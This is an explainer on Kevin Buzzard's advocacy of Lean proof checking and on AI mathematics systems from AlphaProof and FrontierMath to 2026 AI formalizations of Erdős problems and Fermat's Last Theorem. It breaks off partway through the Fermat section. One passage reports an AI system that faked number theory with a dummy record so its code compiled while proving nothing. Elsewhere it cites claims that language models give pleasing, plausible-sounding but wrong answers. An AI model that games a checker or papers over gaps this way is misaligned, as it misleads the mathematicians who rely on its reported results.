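# Kevin Buzzard on AI, formal proof and hype about machines doing mathematics

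## Who Kevin Buzzard is and why he wants computers to check proofs

Kevin Buzzard is a number theorist at Imperial College London and one of the best-known advocates of checking mathematics by computer. Since 2017 he has promoted Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language). He is also often quoted on artificial intelligence (AI) in mathematics, and from 2023 to 2025 he publicly doubted that AI would soon do research. In 2026 AI systems settled open problems, and a model built by Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT), that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. Buzzard was part-way through a five-year grant to do much the same, and he wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that he was delighted. Six weeks later, in *How to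 Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcomed AI's help but objected to calls to put all of mathematics into a computer as fast as possible.

Several years before ChatGPT, Buzzard was worried that published mathematics is less sound than mathematicians assume, and both his delight and his caution come from that worry.

### From Fermat to Lean

Buzzard trained in the area of number theory that produced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He studied at Trinity College, Cambridge, then took a doctorate under Richard Taylor, a former student of Andrew Wiles. Buzzard was a second-year graduate student when Wiles announced his proof in a series of three lectures in Cambridge in June 1993. He went to the first, understood none of it and left for a holiday in Ireland.

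The proof Buzzard missed had a serious gap. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, one reviewer's question exposed it two months into an intensive checking effort. Wiles took about a year to repair the proof, at first alone and later with Taylor, and published a correct version in May 1995.

Buzzard later asked himself what would have followed if nobody had caught the error. 凤凰网's *拥抱AI后，他是世界上最快乐的数学家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Elizabeth Weil's profile of him in *New York Magazine*, reports his answer. Most advanced mathematics has no practical use, he reasoned, so if it is not even correct, it amounts to filling in a sudoku grid and throwing it away. The article also describes a midlife crisis nine years ago, after which he stopped chasing new theorems. Buzzard (2025) described the change less dramatically in *Where is mathematics going?*, a lecture for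 the Simons Foundation. He said that in 2017 he became "disillusioned with the way mathematics research was being done" and looked for solutions in computer science.

There he came across Lean, and he started the Xena Project to train mathematics undergraduates, at Imperial and elsewhere, to use it. The description on the project's blog, Xena, gives his reason as a feeling that "digitising mathematics will be really important one day".

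### How a proof assistant works

A proof in a journal is written in prose and symbols, and it skips whatever the author thinks a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but in practice the number of steps requires a computer. Formalization means writing definitions, statements and proofs in a language that a proof assistant can check. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as the most popular of these languages among mathematicians.

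Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap_halves (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The formal statement comes before the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after it. The statement takes two propositions, p and q, and an assumption, labelled h, that both hold, and concludes that q and p both hold. In the proof, `h.2` is the half of the assumption that gives q, `h.1` is the half that gives p, and the angle brackets join them in the new order. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type its author gave it. If the author forgets to swap the halves and writes `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, Lean reports an error, because that pair proves "p and q".

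Nobody wants to write long proofs at this level of detail, so users rely on tactics, small programs that fill in the tedious steps. Buzzard (2024), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, gives the example of expanding (x + y)³, which takes a surprisingly long string of reorderings and rebracketings from the axioms of algebra. A tactic does it in one line. Even a complicated tactic with bugs doesn't put the result at risk, because the kernel, a small core of the proof assistant, checks the finished proof against the axioms and the rules of logic.

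The only thing left to trust is the kernel. Writing about Coq, an older proof assistant, Buzzard said that "you can choose your level of paranoia." He pointed out that a sceptic can run a finished proof through an independent checker simple enough to inspect by hand, then write a second checker in another language and run it on another machine.

All of these checks test only whether a proof establishes a particular formal statement from particular axioms. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind and, as Tao (2026) notes in *Palomar*, whether somebody has slipped in an extra axiom. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard illustrates a mismatch with a two-line version of FLT that compiles as a statement but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero.

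Nobody can state a theorem about elliptic curves in Lean until someone has defined elliptic curves and everything that definition depends on. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, collects these definitions and theorems about them. Human experts check what goes in, and Buzzard is one of the library's maintainers. By early 2024, Mathlib covered essentially a whole undergraduate mathematics degree and a good deal of master's-level algebra and number theory.

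Research mathematics needs many definitions that Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, does not yet have. In November 2026 it still lacked the cycle class map, which is needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Buzzard reported on his blog, Xena, that one attempt to state the conjecture in Lean therefore took more than 10,000 lines of extra code. A year earlier he had estimated that perhaps several thousand definitions were missing, which he thought manageable. He was more concerned about the quality of the definitions, because Lean rejects a wrong proof but can accept a wrong definition, which then changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

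### The case against the literature

Buzzard's complaint about mathematical publishing starts with the length of papers. In his area, papers of 100 or even 200 pages are not uncommon, and they may cite 50 to 100 others. Referees work unpaid, and by convention it is "not the job of the referee to check all the details". Buzzard says papers are rarely incorrect, sometimes incomplete and perhaps often poorly refereed. Some key information is never published because it is "known to the experts", and he points out that those experts will die. To show the scale of the problem, he cites the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Mathematicians had completed the proof by 2004, but in September 2025 they were still trying to write its roughly 10,000 pages down coherently.

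This criticism is mostly about bad record-keeping. Even when a theorem is true and a dozen living people know why, a newcomer with a good library may have no way to reconstruct the argument.

Buzzard worries most about the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems begun by Robert Langlands in the 1960s. It connects whole-number equations with highly symmetric functions from a different part of mathematics, so that problems about one become problems about the other. Wiles and Taylor proved FLT by establishing a piece of it. Modern proofs in the program often run past a hundred pages and rely on a dozen or more older proofs of similar length. Buzzard fears that an error in an early proof would spread through everything that depends on it, as in a game of telephone, the comparison used in the account by 凤凰网. He calls this his "paranoia", and in September 2026 he looked forward to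 learning whether it was justified as machines worked through the literature. He expected them to flag incomplete arguments, which is a weaker claim than predicting that famous theorems will turn out false.

### The gap in divided powers

Buzzard's own project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem provided an early test case. In a December 2024 post on Xena, "Fermat's Last Theorem — how it's going", he wrote that after two months he already had "one interesting story", about a piece of algebra from the 1960s called the theory of divided powers.

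The expression xⁿ/n! is common in calculus, but in many of the number systems that number theorists use, division by n! is not allowed. A divided power structure replaces the expression with a family of maps γₙ, defined on a suitable part of the number system (an ideal), that obey the same rules as xⁿ/n! would. For instance, multiplying γₘ(x) by γₙ(x) gives γₘ₊ₙ(x) times the binomial coefficient (m+n)!/(m!n!).

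Sometimes the fractions still make sense. In the p-adic integers, a number system built around a prime p, division by p is not always possible. But if x is a multiple of p, then xⁿ contains at least n factors of p, while n! contains at most n, so n! divides xⁿ. *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025) uses this as its basic example.

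Henri Cartan introduced divided powers in the 1950s and Norbert Roby proved the main theorems in the following decade, according to *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (de Frutos-Fernández, 2025). Roby's central object was the universal divided power algebra, the most general such structure one can build from given ingredients, just as polynomials are the most general expressions in given variables. The underlying ring is easy to define, but showing that it carries divided powers is hard. The result matters because Pierre Berthelot used divided powers to develop crystalline cohomology, which Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández count, together with its successors, among the tools behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

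Roby's construction contained a mistake. Antoine Chambert-Loir found it while translating the theory for Lean, according to a summary of *New Scientist*'s report that Wheeler (2024) posted under the title *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*. The repair was quick because Berthelot and Arthur Ogus's book on crystalline cohomology already sketched a different proof that avoids the problem. Roby's result is true, crystalline cohomology remains sound, and FLT now has a complete formal proof.

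The episode fits the modest version of Buzzard's argument very well, but it doesn't support the more alarming version, in which something important turns out to be false. A widely used theory rested on a faulty proof that had been in print for nearly sixty years, and the way around it was a sketch in another book. The sketch still left a lot to do. Berthelot and Ogus summarize the constructions in 15 pages, while Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández put the full details at over 100. In December 2025, the two were still working on the formalization, after around 10,500 new lines of code.

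### Why most experts are less worried

Most number theorists do not share Buzzard's anxiety. He is 99.9% sure that the proof of FLT is right, but he wrote on Xena that most of his colleagues are 100% sure. Their confidence is reasonable, because mathematicians rework, simplify and build on the proofs of important theorems, and serious errors tend to surface along the way. The standard example is the gap in Wiles's proof, which human readers found within months and human mathematicians closed. The divided-powers story can also be read as support for their view, since the experts had a sound proof before anybody opened Lean. Buzzard concedes that, according to historians, the literature has been in this state for at least a century, and mathematics has not collapsed in that time.

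Many mathematicians also object to the emphasis on certainty, because they think the point of a proof is to advance human understanding and a certificate of correctness does little for that. Buzzard has a lot of sympathy with them. In an interview with Zheng, in *Submarines Don't Swim*, he said that one hopes to see some beauty in a proof, and he worried about computers settling questions with an "incomprehensible blob of logic".

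The reassurance about errors is strongest for famous results. Several mathematicians spent months on Wiles's manuscript, whereas a technical paper read only by a small circle gets a referee or two before later authors cite it. Roby's paper was closer to the second kind, yet famous results depended on it. One example cannot show how many more papers like it there are. Buzzard thought he had found other errors. The abstract of *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard 2025) lists among the unexpected consequences of his project "some old mathematics which we've poked holes" in, though this may well include the same gap.

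### How Lean won over research mathematicians

For a long time none of this mattered much, because proof assistants were far from handling research in Buzzard's field, though they had some impressive successes elsewhere. Georges Gonthier formalized the four-colour theorem, then led a team that spent six years on the Feit–Thompson theorem about finite groups. Thomas Hales formalized his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack balls, after the *Annals of Mathematics* would print it only with a disclaimer that the referees were not fully certain. The journal has since dropped the disclaimer. But as Buzzard observed, these theorems are about fairly simple objects (maps, finite groups and balls in space). The objects of modern number theory take years of study just to define.

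In 2019 Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized the definition of a perfectoid space, a geometric object that Peter Scholze had introduced and that helped him win a Fields Medal. They showed that Lean could express the definition and the many other definitions it depends on, but they did not formalize Scholze's major theorems about these spaces.

In December 2020, Scholze wrote a guest post on Buzzard's blog asking for a formal check of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. Much of their new approach to analysis would depend on it, but he was not entirely sure of the proof and doubted that others had gone through the details. Commelin and Adam Topaz led the effort, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which confirmed the theorem in 2022.

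The work also simplified the proof. Clausen and Scholze had relied on a theorem of Breen and Deligne, which brought in a difficult part of topology, the stable homotopy groups of spheres. Because the computer tracked exactly what the argument needed, the team found that they could use much less and remove that dependency entirely. I think this is better evidence for Buzzard's program than the divided-powers gap, because one of the world's leading mathematicians wanted more certainty than his peers could give him, and formalization provided it.

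In some fields, formalization was catching up with publication. Thomas Bloom knew nothing about Lean when he proved a conjecture of Erdős and Graham in 2021, but he and Bhavik Mehta had formalized the full proof before the paper received a referee's report. But writing a proof in Lean still took far longer than writing it on paper, even for experts. When Buzzard began formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, he described the next five years to Zheng as "a manual translation task".

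## AlphaProof, FrontierMath and his doubts of 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Buzzard gave an online talk to mathematics undergraduates called *Will computers prove theorems?* In the abstract, he considered whether in ten years you would be able to type the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, into a machine, press a button and get a correct proof. "My guess is no," he wrote. He was more hopeful about lesser kinds of help. He thought that within the same ten years machines might give mathematicians ideas or understand the state of the art, and readers might be able to choose how much detail a paper shows them.

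Some of this help already existed. Researchers at Google DeepMind had trained a neural network on data about millions of knots, and it learned to predict an algebraic property of a knot from geometric measurements. Mathematicians looked at which measurements mattered most to the predictions, came up with a new conjecture, and proved it themselves.

Language models did much worse when they had to do the proving. On his slides for the 2023 talk, Buzzard asked ChatGPT to prove that infinitely many primes end in 7. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes doesn't carry over, because a number ending in 7 may have no prime factor that ends in 7 (57 is 3 × 19). ChatGPT's attempt was "very wrong". Lean had a correct proof about 150 kilobytes long, but only because Mario Carneiro had written one for another proof assistant, along with a program to translate it. Buzzard suggested combining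 the language model, which could work alone but produced nonsense, with the proof assistant, which was accurate but needed a human to supply the proofs.

### How AlphaProof works

Google DeepMind did this on a large scale with AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the details in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* in November 2025.

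During a proof, Lean keeps a list of the available facts and the remaining goals. AlphaProof's neural network, a language model with 3 billion parameters, takes this list as text and produces several candidate tactics, along with an estimate of how much work is left. Lean runs the candidates. Some fail, and each of the others leads to a new list, from which the process repeats. This builds a tree of partial proofs, and the search spends most of its effort on the branches the network rates as most promising.

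Suppose the goal is to find a prime larger than n. One good tactic is to let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Every whole number from 2 to n divides n!, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves remainder 1, and p must be larger than n. Lean can check each of these steps, but somebody or something has to think of n! + 1 first. The network is meant to make suggestions like that.

The network improves by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. An attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or time runs out. Training then makes the network more likely to suggest the tactics that worked. Lean checks the proofs, so no human has to mark millions of attempts, and a plausible but wrong proof gets no credit.

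DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of code and mathematics, then on roughly 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. The trial-and-error stage required far more problems than people had ever formalized, so a version of DeepMind's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of these could be mistranslations, but they did little harm because AlphaProof can still practise by trying to prove or disprove them.

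On the hardest problems, AlphaProof goes through another round of training while it works. It generates simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem, learns from attempting them, and returns to the original. This takes a lot of computing. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes of computing on one of Google's AI chips, and 58% with the equivalent of 500 days on one chip. Even then it solved only a fifth of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, compared with about three quarters in number theory.

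### Silver at the 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of them. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), their solutions earned 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Only five human contestants solved the hardest of the four.

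Human experts had first translated the problems into formal language. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model generated hundreds of guesses. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, then worked on the rest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took two to three days for each of the three problems it solved. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who marked the solutions with Joseph Myers, wrote that human contestants would have scored higher with that much time. Scientific American reported that he still considered the result well beyond what earlier automatic provers could do.

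Buzzard called AlphaProof the biggest success of 2024. It didn't make him think machines were about to do research, because the problems it solved, however hard, need only school-level techniques. That October, Buzzard wrote in the abstract of a public lecture at Stanford, *Can AI do mathematics?* (2024), that research mathematicians "can currently sleep easy -- but for how long?"

Buzzard could speak from experience about the gap between Olympiad problems and research, having won an Olympiad gold medal in 1987. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, published after the 2025 competition, he says that when he arrived in Cambridge as an undergraduate with his medal, he was no use to any of the researchers there. Hubert and colleagues make a related point about AlphaProof, that Olympiad problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, whereas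 research also involves inventing new ones. Buzzard's experience is a fair guide to what a medal was worth in 2024 but a poor guide to what would come next, since a machine may get from a medal to a doctorate faster than he did.

### FrontierMath and the 25% score

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems it had written with more than 60 mathematicians. At the time, AI systems could solve fewer than 2% of them, according to the announcement quoted by Eric (2024) in *FrontierMath*.

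FrontierMath problems require finding something, usually a number, rather than proving a theorem. Marking hundreds of research-level proofs would require many expensive experts, but a computer can compare two lists of numbers in a fraction of a second. Epoch published five sample problems and kept the rest secret so that language models could not learn the answers from the internet. The sample answers are whole numbers such as 367707, so a random guess is unlikely to be right.

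Buzzard had told *Science* that a system able to ace the collection would mean "game over for mathematicians". He thought AI was a long way from that, but added that he had been wrong before. A month later OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25% on it.

"I was shocked," Buzzard wrote in his December 2024 post *Can AI do maths yet?* He had put AI at undergraduate level or below and had expected FrontierMath to stay beyond it for a couple of years, because he had found the sample problems hard himself. He could do only two, both in his own area. He could do the third problem fairly quickly because he knew a trick from p-adic number theory, and he knew how to do the fifth using the Weil conjectures for curves, though he didn't work out its 13-digit answer. He couldn't do the first two. He thought he might have made progress on the fourth with real effort, but he read the solution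 instead.

Then Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, commented that a quarter of the problems in the collection were in the style of the Olympiad or an undergraduate course. This puzzled Buzzard, who would not have described any of the five samples that way. It also made o3's score less alarming, since a model might get 25% by solving only the easy quarter. He decided to wait for a score nearer 50% before being surprised, since that would require solving problems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.

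Outsiders could not tell which problems o3 had solved, and the evidence on the smaller o3-mini was contradictory. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath overall and 28% of the hardest tier, so its score did not seem to come mainly from easy questions. In Epoch's own test it scored 11%, with much better results on the easiest tier. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay by a former Olympiad silver medallist, set out both results. Glazer explained in a comment that OpenAI had given the model far more time to reason than ordinary users got.

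Buzzard's trust in the benchmark fell further in January 2025, when it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to some of the questions. Glazer confirmed this. Buzzard felt that he and others had been "tricked" into talking up the benchmark in public. Outsiders therefore had to take o3's score partly on trust, though the funding and access don't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. On April 18, 2025, Epoch published its own result for o3, close to 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* explains that both the model and the set of problems might have changed since December, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the earlier one was false.

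Buzzard later admitted that he was angry when he decided to build a rival collection for free, while Epoch was offering $7,500 a problem. He asked number theorists for secret problems with whole-number answers and hoped for at least 20, ideally far more. He received 15 within days and only one more after that. Some came without solutions, which left him with hard problems to solve himself.

### Why a correct number is not a proof

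Buzzard thought that even a perfect collection of this kind would have tested the wrong skill. Mathematicians spend most of their time looking for ideas and proofs, and guessing an answer is often easier than justifying it. Someone who computes the first few cases and spots a pattern may write down the right number without knowing why the pattern continues.

He also found that models applied formulas without checking the conditions attached to them. In early 2025 he asked four models for the dimension of a space of modular forms, the highly symmetric functions that appear in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The standard rule gives zero when a quantity called the weight is odd, and a messy formula when it is even. Buzzard set the weight to 3¹⁰⁰, which is odd because 3 is odd. All four models used the formula for even weights, which gives a gigantic number. The question exposed the mistake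 through a numerical answer, but only because Buzzard had designed it to. If he had picked an even weight, a model that never checked the condition would still have given the right answer.

Repeated attempts make the scores even harder to interpret. In October 2025 somebody sent Buzzard results for FrontierMath's hardest tier in which many AI agents tried each problem, and it counted as solved if any of them got it right once. He proposed his own entry, a four-line Python program that prints 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. It would eventually get full marks on any question with a whole-number answer, but nobody would know which of its outputs to believe.

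The essay on FrontierMath supports him with a different kind of test. Its author tried o3-mini on Hungarian school competition problems that require proofs and found it weaker than he had been at about fifteen. When Glazer heard of o3's 25%, he had expected that model to "crush the IMO". The essay's author used the ordinary public version of o3-mini, so computing time may explain some of the gap. Even so, a score on FrontierMath had misled the people who built it about what a model could prove.

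### Did language models need Lean?

If language models could not reason reliably, one solution was to have a program check their output. By April 2025 Buzzard was arguing that further progress required a trusted verifier, such as Lean.

The evidence that month seemed to support him. Van Doorn (2025) reported on the study *Proof or Bluff* in a thread of the same name on the Lean community's forum. The study tested the latest public reasoning models on the problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, asking for full proofs. The models averaged fewer than 2 points out of 42. Buzzard replied that in December he had seen equally "abysmal" answers to the Putnam exam, an American undergraduate competition, whereas AlphaProof had done respectably by using Lean.

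This comparison did not isolate the effect of Lean, because AlphaProof also had weeks of specialised training and days to spend on each problem. Van Doorn shared Buzzard's view but wondered whether new techniques might produce much better proofs without a verifier. Oliver Nash noted that many capable mathematicians would also do dismally on such problems if they had never trained for them. The day after the thread began, another participant reported that Google's new Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 25% on the same test.

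The 2025 IMO settled the matter for problems of that kind. On July 19 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. According to Alexander Wei's announcement, which Willison quotes, the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a gold-level result two days later, and it too had dropped formal languages. In another forum thread, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), Jason Rute recalled that a year earlier Lean had been the only way for AI to do well at the Olympiad.

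Lean-based systems did well too. The start-up Harmonic announced a gold-level score, and ByteDance's Seed Prover reached silver after three days and gold after further attempts. But Buzzard had said that a verifier was necessary, and in less than four months that claim proved false for Olympiad problems. He correctly predicted the result itself, writing in December 2024 that he was sure machines would reach gold standard in 2025.

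His August 2025 round-up of the competition was irritable, but many of his complaints were sound. The organisers had set no rules for AI, so companies could "both set and mark their own homework". OpenAI's graders, who were former medallists, could not know exactly where an official marker would deduct points, because the marking scheme is secret. The IMO's president said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods or rule out human involvement. MathArena, an independent group, tested the best models then available to the public and found that none did well enough for a bronze medal.

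Buzzard also played down the improvement, arguing that a year's work had gained "one point" on a school-level test, because AI had finished one point below the gold threshold in 2024 and exactly on it in 2025. This undersells the change. The score rose from 28 to 35, equivalent to an extra problem, and OpenAI's model worked directly from the English text in two exam sessions, whereas AlphaProof had needed days and a team of human translators.

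Someone at Google had told the press that mathematicians were less than a year away from using AI to solve open research problems. Buzzard called this "completely unjustified". He was right that an Olympiad medal could not establish it, but later events soon gave the prediction some support. Before the end of the year, Harmonic's system Aristotle settled a question that Paul Erdős had listed as open in 1997. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post on Buzzard's blog, Alexeev describes starting the program on a Friday night and waking to an email with the result. The result was some way from the frontier of research, since the proof was short and Erdős had probably meant to ask something harder, but Aristotle found it without human help.

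Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, which fits what remained of Buzzard's argument by October 2025. He argued that research breakthroughs often run to 50 pages or more, and that a single false claim can invalidate the whole proof. He also wrote that language models tend to give answers that please the user, and will produce plausible rubbish where a human researcher would admit to being stuck. Journal editors had told him horror stories about floods of machine-written papers. An Olympiad proof is short enough for three former medallists to read carefully, but a verifier is far more valuable when there are thousands of pages and few people willing to read them.

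### Teaching Lean the language of research

In his Simons Foundation lecture of September 2025, Buzzard compared combining a language model with Lean to an earlier fix for arithmetic. Language models were bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers until they learned to write a short Python program to do it. Writing Lean might similarly eliminate false steps in proofs, but only for problems that can be expressed in Lean.

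He had previously named two obstacles to this plan, a shortage of Lean code for models to learn from and a shortage of definitions in Mathlib. He now thought that the Olympiad systems had overcome the first. He went through recent issues of the *Annals of Mathematics* to find out which definitions were missing. Mathlib had none for Calabi–Yau varieties, algebraic stacks or automorphic representations, all of which graduate students use every day.

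In the lecture, he still thought machines were far from doing research. He said that mathematicians had learned nothing profound from language models or proof assistants, and that neither had had a "Deep Blue moment", a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He called getting a system to prove the Riemann hypothesis "currently science fiction". He considered it more realistic to have machines translate the existing literature into Lean, and pointed to the start-up Math Inc., whose system had just formalized a proof of the prime number theorem. Humans had broken the proof into small pieces and added detail whenever the machine got stuck.

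In *Accelerating mathematics*, a post from early 2026, Buzzard asks how someone with a lot of money might speed this up. His main example is the Langlands program, whose conjectures nobody can state in Lean without first defining an automorphic representation. Writing that definition requires knowing both the mathematics and Lean. Few people know both, universities rarely reward the work, and technology companies kept hiring the people he trained. Even finished code had to wait, because more than 2,000 contributions to Mathlib were queued for expert review. A new body, the Mathlib Initiative, was paying reviewers to reduce the backlog, and Buzzard thought funding it was one clear way to help.

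Machines could write definitions much faster, but somebody would still have to check them. One way to gain confidence in a definition is to prove a substantial theorem that should follow from it. Buzzard was asked what would convince him that an AI had correctly defined reductive groups, a prerequisite for automorphic representations. He suggested a formal proof of their classification, because the known classification would probably fail if the definition were wrong. But that proof would be a very long project, and he thought AI could not do it alone.

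Buzzard concluded that humans were still doing essentially all formalization. This was already out of date for Erdős problems, where Aristotle had written most of the public formal solutions by late 2025. His explanation was that Erdős problems are always easy to state, even if they are hard to solve, so Lean already had the definitions needed to state them.

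## Fermat's Last Theorem and the AI formalizations of 2026

Another easily stated Erdős problem gave Buzzard his first big surprise of 2026. If you place n points in the plane, how many pairs can be distance 1 apart? Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found in 1946 that rescaling the grid does better. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1, which gives about 8n pairs. Better choices than 65 give n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, which grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

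On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many n, its construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The model replaced them with larger number systems, called number fields, that contain many more elements of length 1. The construction needs an infinite tower of these fields, and a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s provides one.

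Several mathematicians vouched for the proof. Buzzard wrote in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that he knew many of them and trusted "a few". He wanted to know whether anybody had formalized the proof in Lean, and nobody had.

### From a conditional proof to a complete one

Less than a week later, the Fields medallist Michael Freedman emailed him a Lean version, which Freedman's company had produced with an AI system called Aleph Prover (Logical Intelligence, *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove*, 2026). The Lean version was 33,087 lines long and assumed two textbook theorems that Mathlib lacked.

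Both theorems concern a group that describes the symmetries of the tower. Let d be the number of generators the group needs and r the number of relations between them. The first theorem is that d² < 4r if the tower stops, because the group is then finite. The second gives an upper bound on r. For towers built in steps of degree 3 over a cubic field with three real embeddings, for instance, r is at most d + 2. If d is 6, then r is at most 8, so 4r is at most 32. This is less than d², which is 36, so the tower never stops.

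Lean cannot check whether an assumption matches the textbook. Buzzard found errors in how Aleph Prover's first attempt stated the two theorems, and the system corrected them in a second attempt. He was then satisfied that it had reduced the counterexample to known number theory.

That number theory was the hard part. Buzzard estimated that proving it takes more than 100 pages, including much of global class field theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. In 2025 he helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory. A year later, the local part was nearly formalized, but the global part was still open.

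Other AI systems ran into the same problem. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) assumed the same two theorems but needed only 14,831 lines. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that could not add assumptions, so it faked the number theory with a dummy record in place of a number field. The code compiled but proved nothing useful, and the system got stuck when later steps needed the real objects. On June 11, several AI systems working together avoided the problem by formalizing a weaker counterexample in one working day. According to *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, this refuted Erdős's original bound without the difficult tower.

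Then, on June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization of the stronger result, with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. He had steered OpenAI's new model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million lines. Because a Lean program can execute commands on the computer that compiles it, Buzzard ran the code in an isolated environment. He found that it contained real theorems of global class field theory. He wrote on Xena that this was perhaps when "the penny really dropped" for him, and he now considered large AI-written developments of mathematics inevitable.

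The line-count comparison with Mathlib exaggerates the difference in mathematical content. Aleph Prover used more than twice as many lines as its rival for the same conditional result, so line counts partly measure verbosity. Mathlib's maintainers also work to keep its code general and reusable. But in 2025 Buzzard thought formalizing global class field theory was "a fantasy", and a machine has now formalized a substantial piece of it.

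### A counterexample in 1,076 lines

If a finite group has n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the identity, and mathematicians say that n "kills" the group. For example, four quarter-turns of a square bring it back to where it started.

A group scheme is a more flexible kind of group, defined by polynomial equations that make sense in many number systems. Take the equation x² = 1, with multiplication as the group operation. It has two integer solutions, 1 and −1. In a field where 2 equals 0, the equation becomes (x − 1)² = 0, whose only solution is 1. The group scheme still has order 2, because the order counts that solution twice. The usual proof works with individual elements, so it doesn't apply to group schemes.

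In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck asked whether the order of a finite flat group scheme always kills it. Flatness keeps the order from changing abruptly as the number system varies. Pierre Deligne proved around 1970 that the order does kill the group scheme when the group operation is commutative, and René Schoof settled a further class of cases in 2001, as *Lagrange's theorem for a family of finite flat group schemes* (2024) recounts. In July 2026 Sol found a group scheme of order 4 that 4 does not kill. Deligne's theorem implies that it is not commutative, unlike every ordinary group with four elements.

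The mathematician Akhil Mathew sent Buzzard the 12-page argument on July 11, the day after a workshop. Buzzard replied that he was not reading AI-generated mathematics written in ordinary language and asked for a Lean version. He had recently missed a false claim in an AI-written exposition, and on the first day of the workshop the makers of an AI formalization tool told him that their tool had found an explicit counterexample to it. Four hours after Buzzard's reply, Mathew reported that Anthropic's model Fable had formalized the entire argument.

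Buzzard skimmed the 1,076 lines to make sure they wouldn't delete his files, then compiled them. The statement described the group scheme using Hopf algebras, which represent a group by the functions on it. He trusted Mathlib's existing definition of these. He checked that the theorem's statement meant there was a counterexample, and that Lean accepted the proof. This took less than five minutes, and he never had to follow the argument.

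Over lunch at Imperial, a colleague said that such an easy counterexample showed people had given the question little thought. Buzzard had once spent a week working hard on it, and he thought his colleague was in the denial stage of grief.

However, Fortune (2026) reported on July 21 that Buzzard thought AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. The two results that had surprised him were consistent with that view, since the Grothendieck counterexample was short and the long part of the Erdős formalization came from existing literature.

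### Two routes to Fermat

Buzzard's own project, which began in 2024, also aimed to formalize an existing proof. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, gave him £1 million over five years. He chose a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that draws on ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare, Richard Taylor and others. He promised to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, so those results did not have to be formalized yet. The plan for the first phase alone was 86 pages long.

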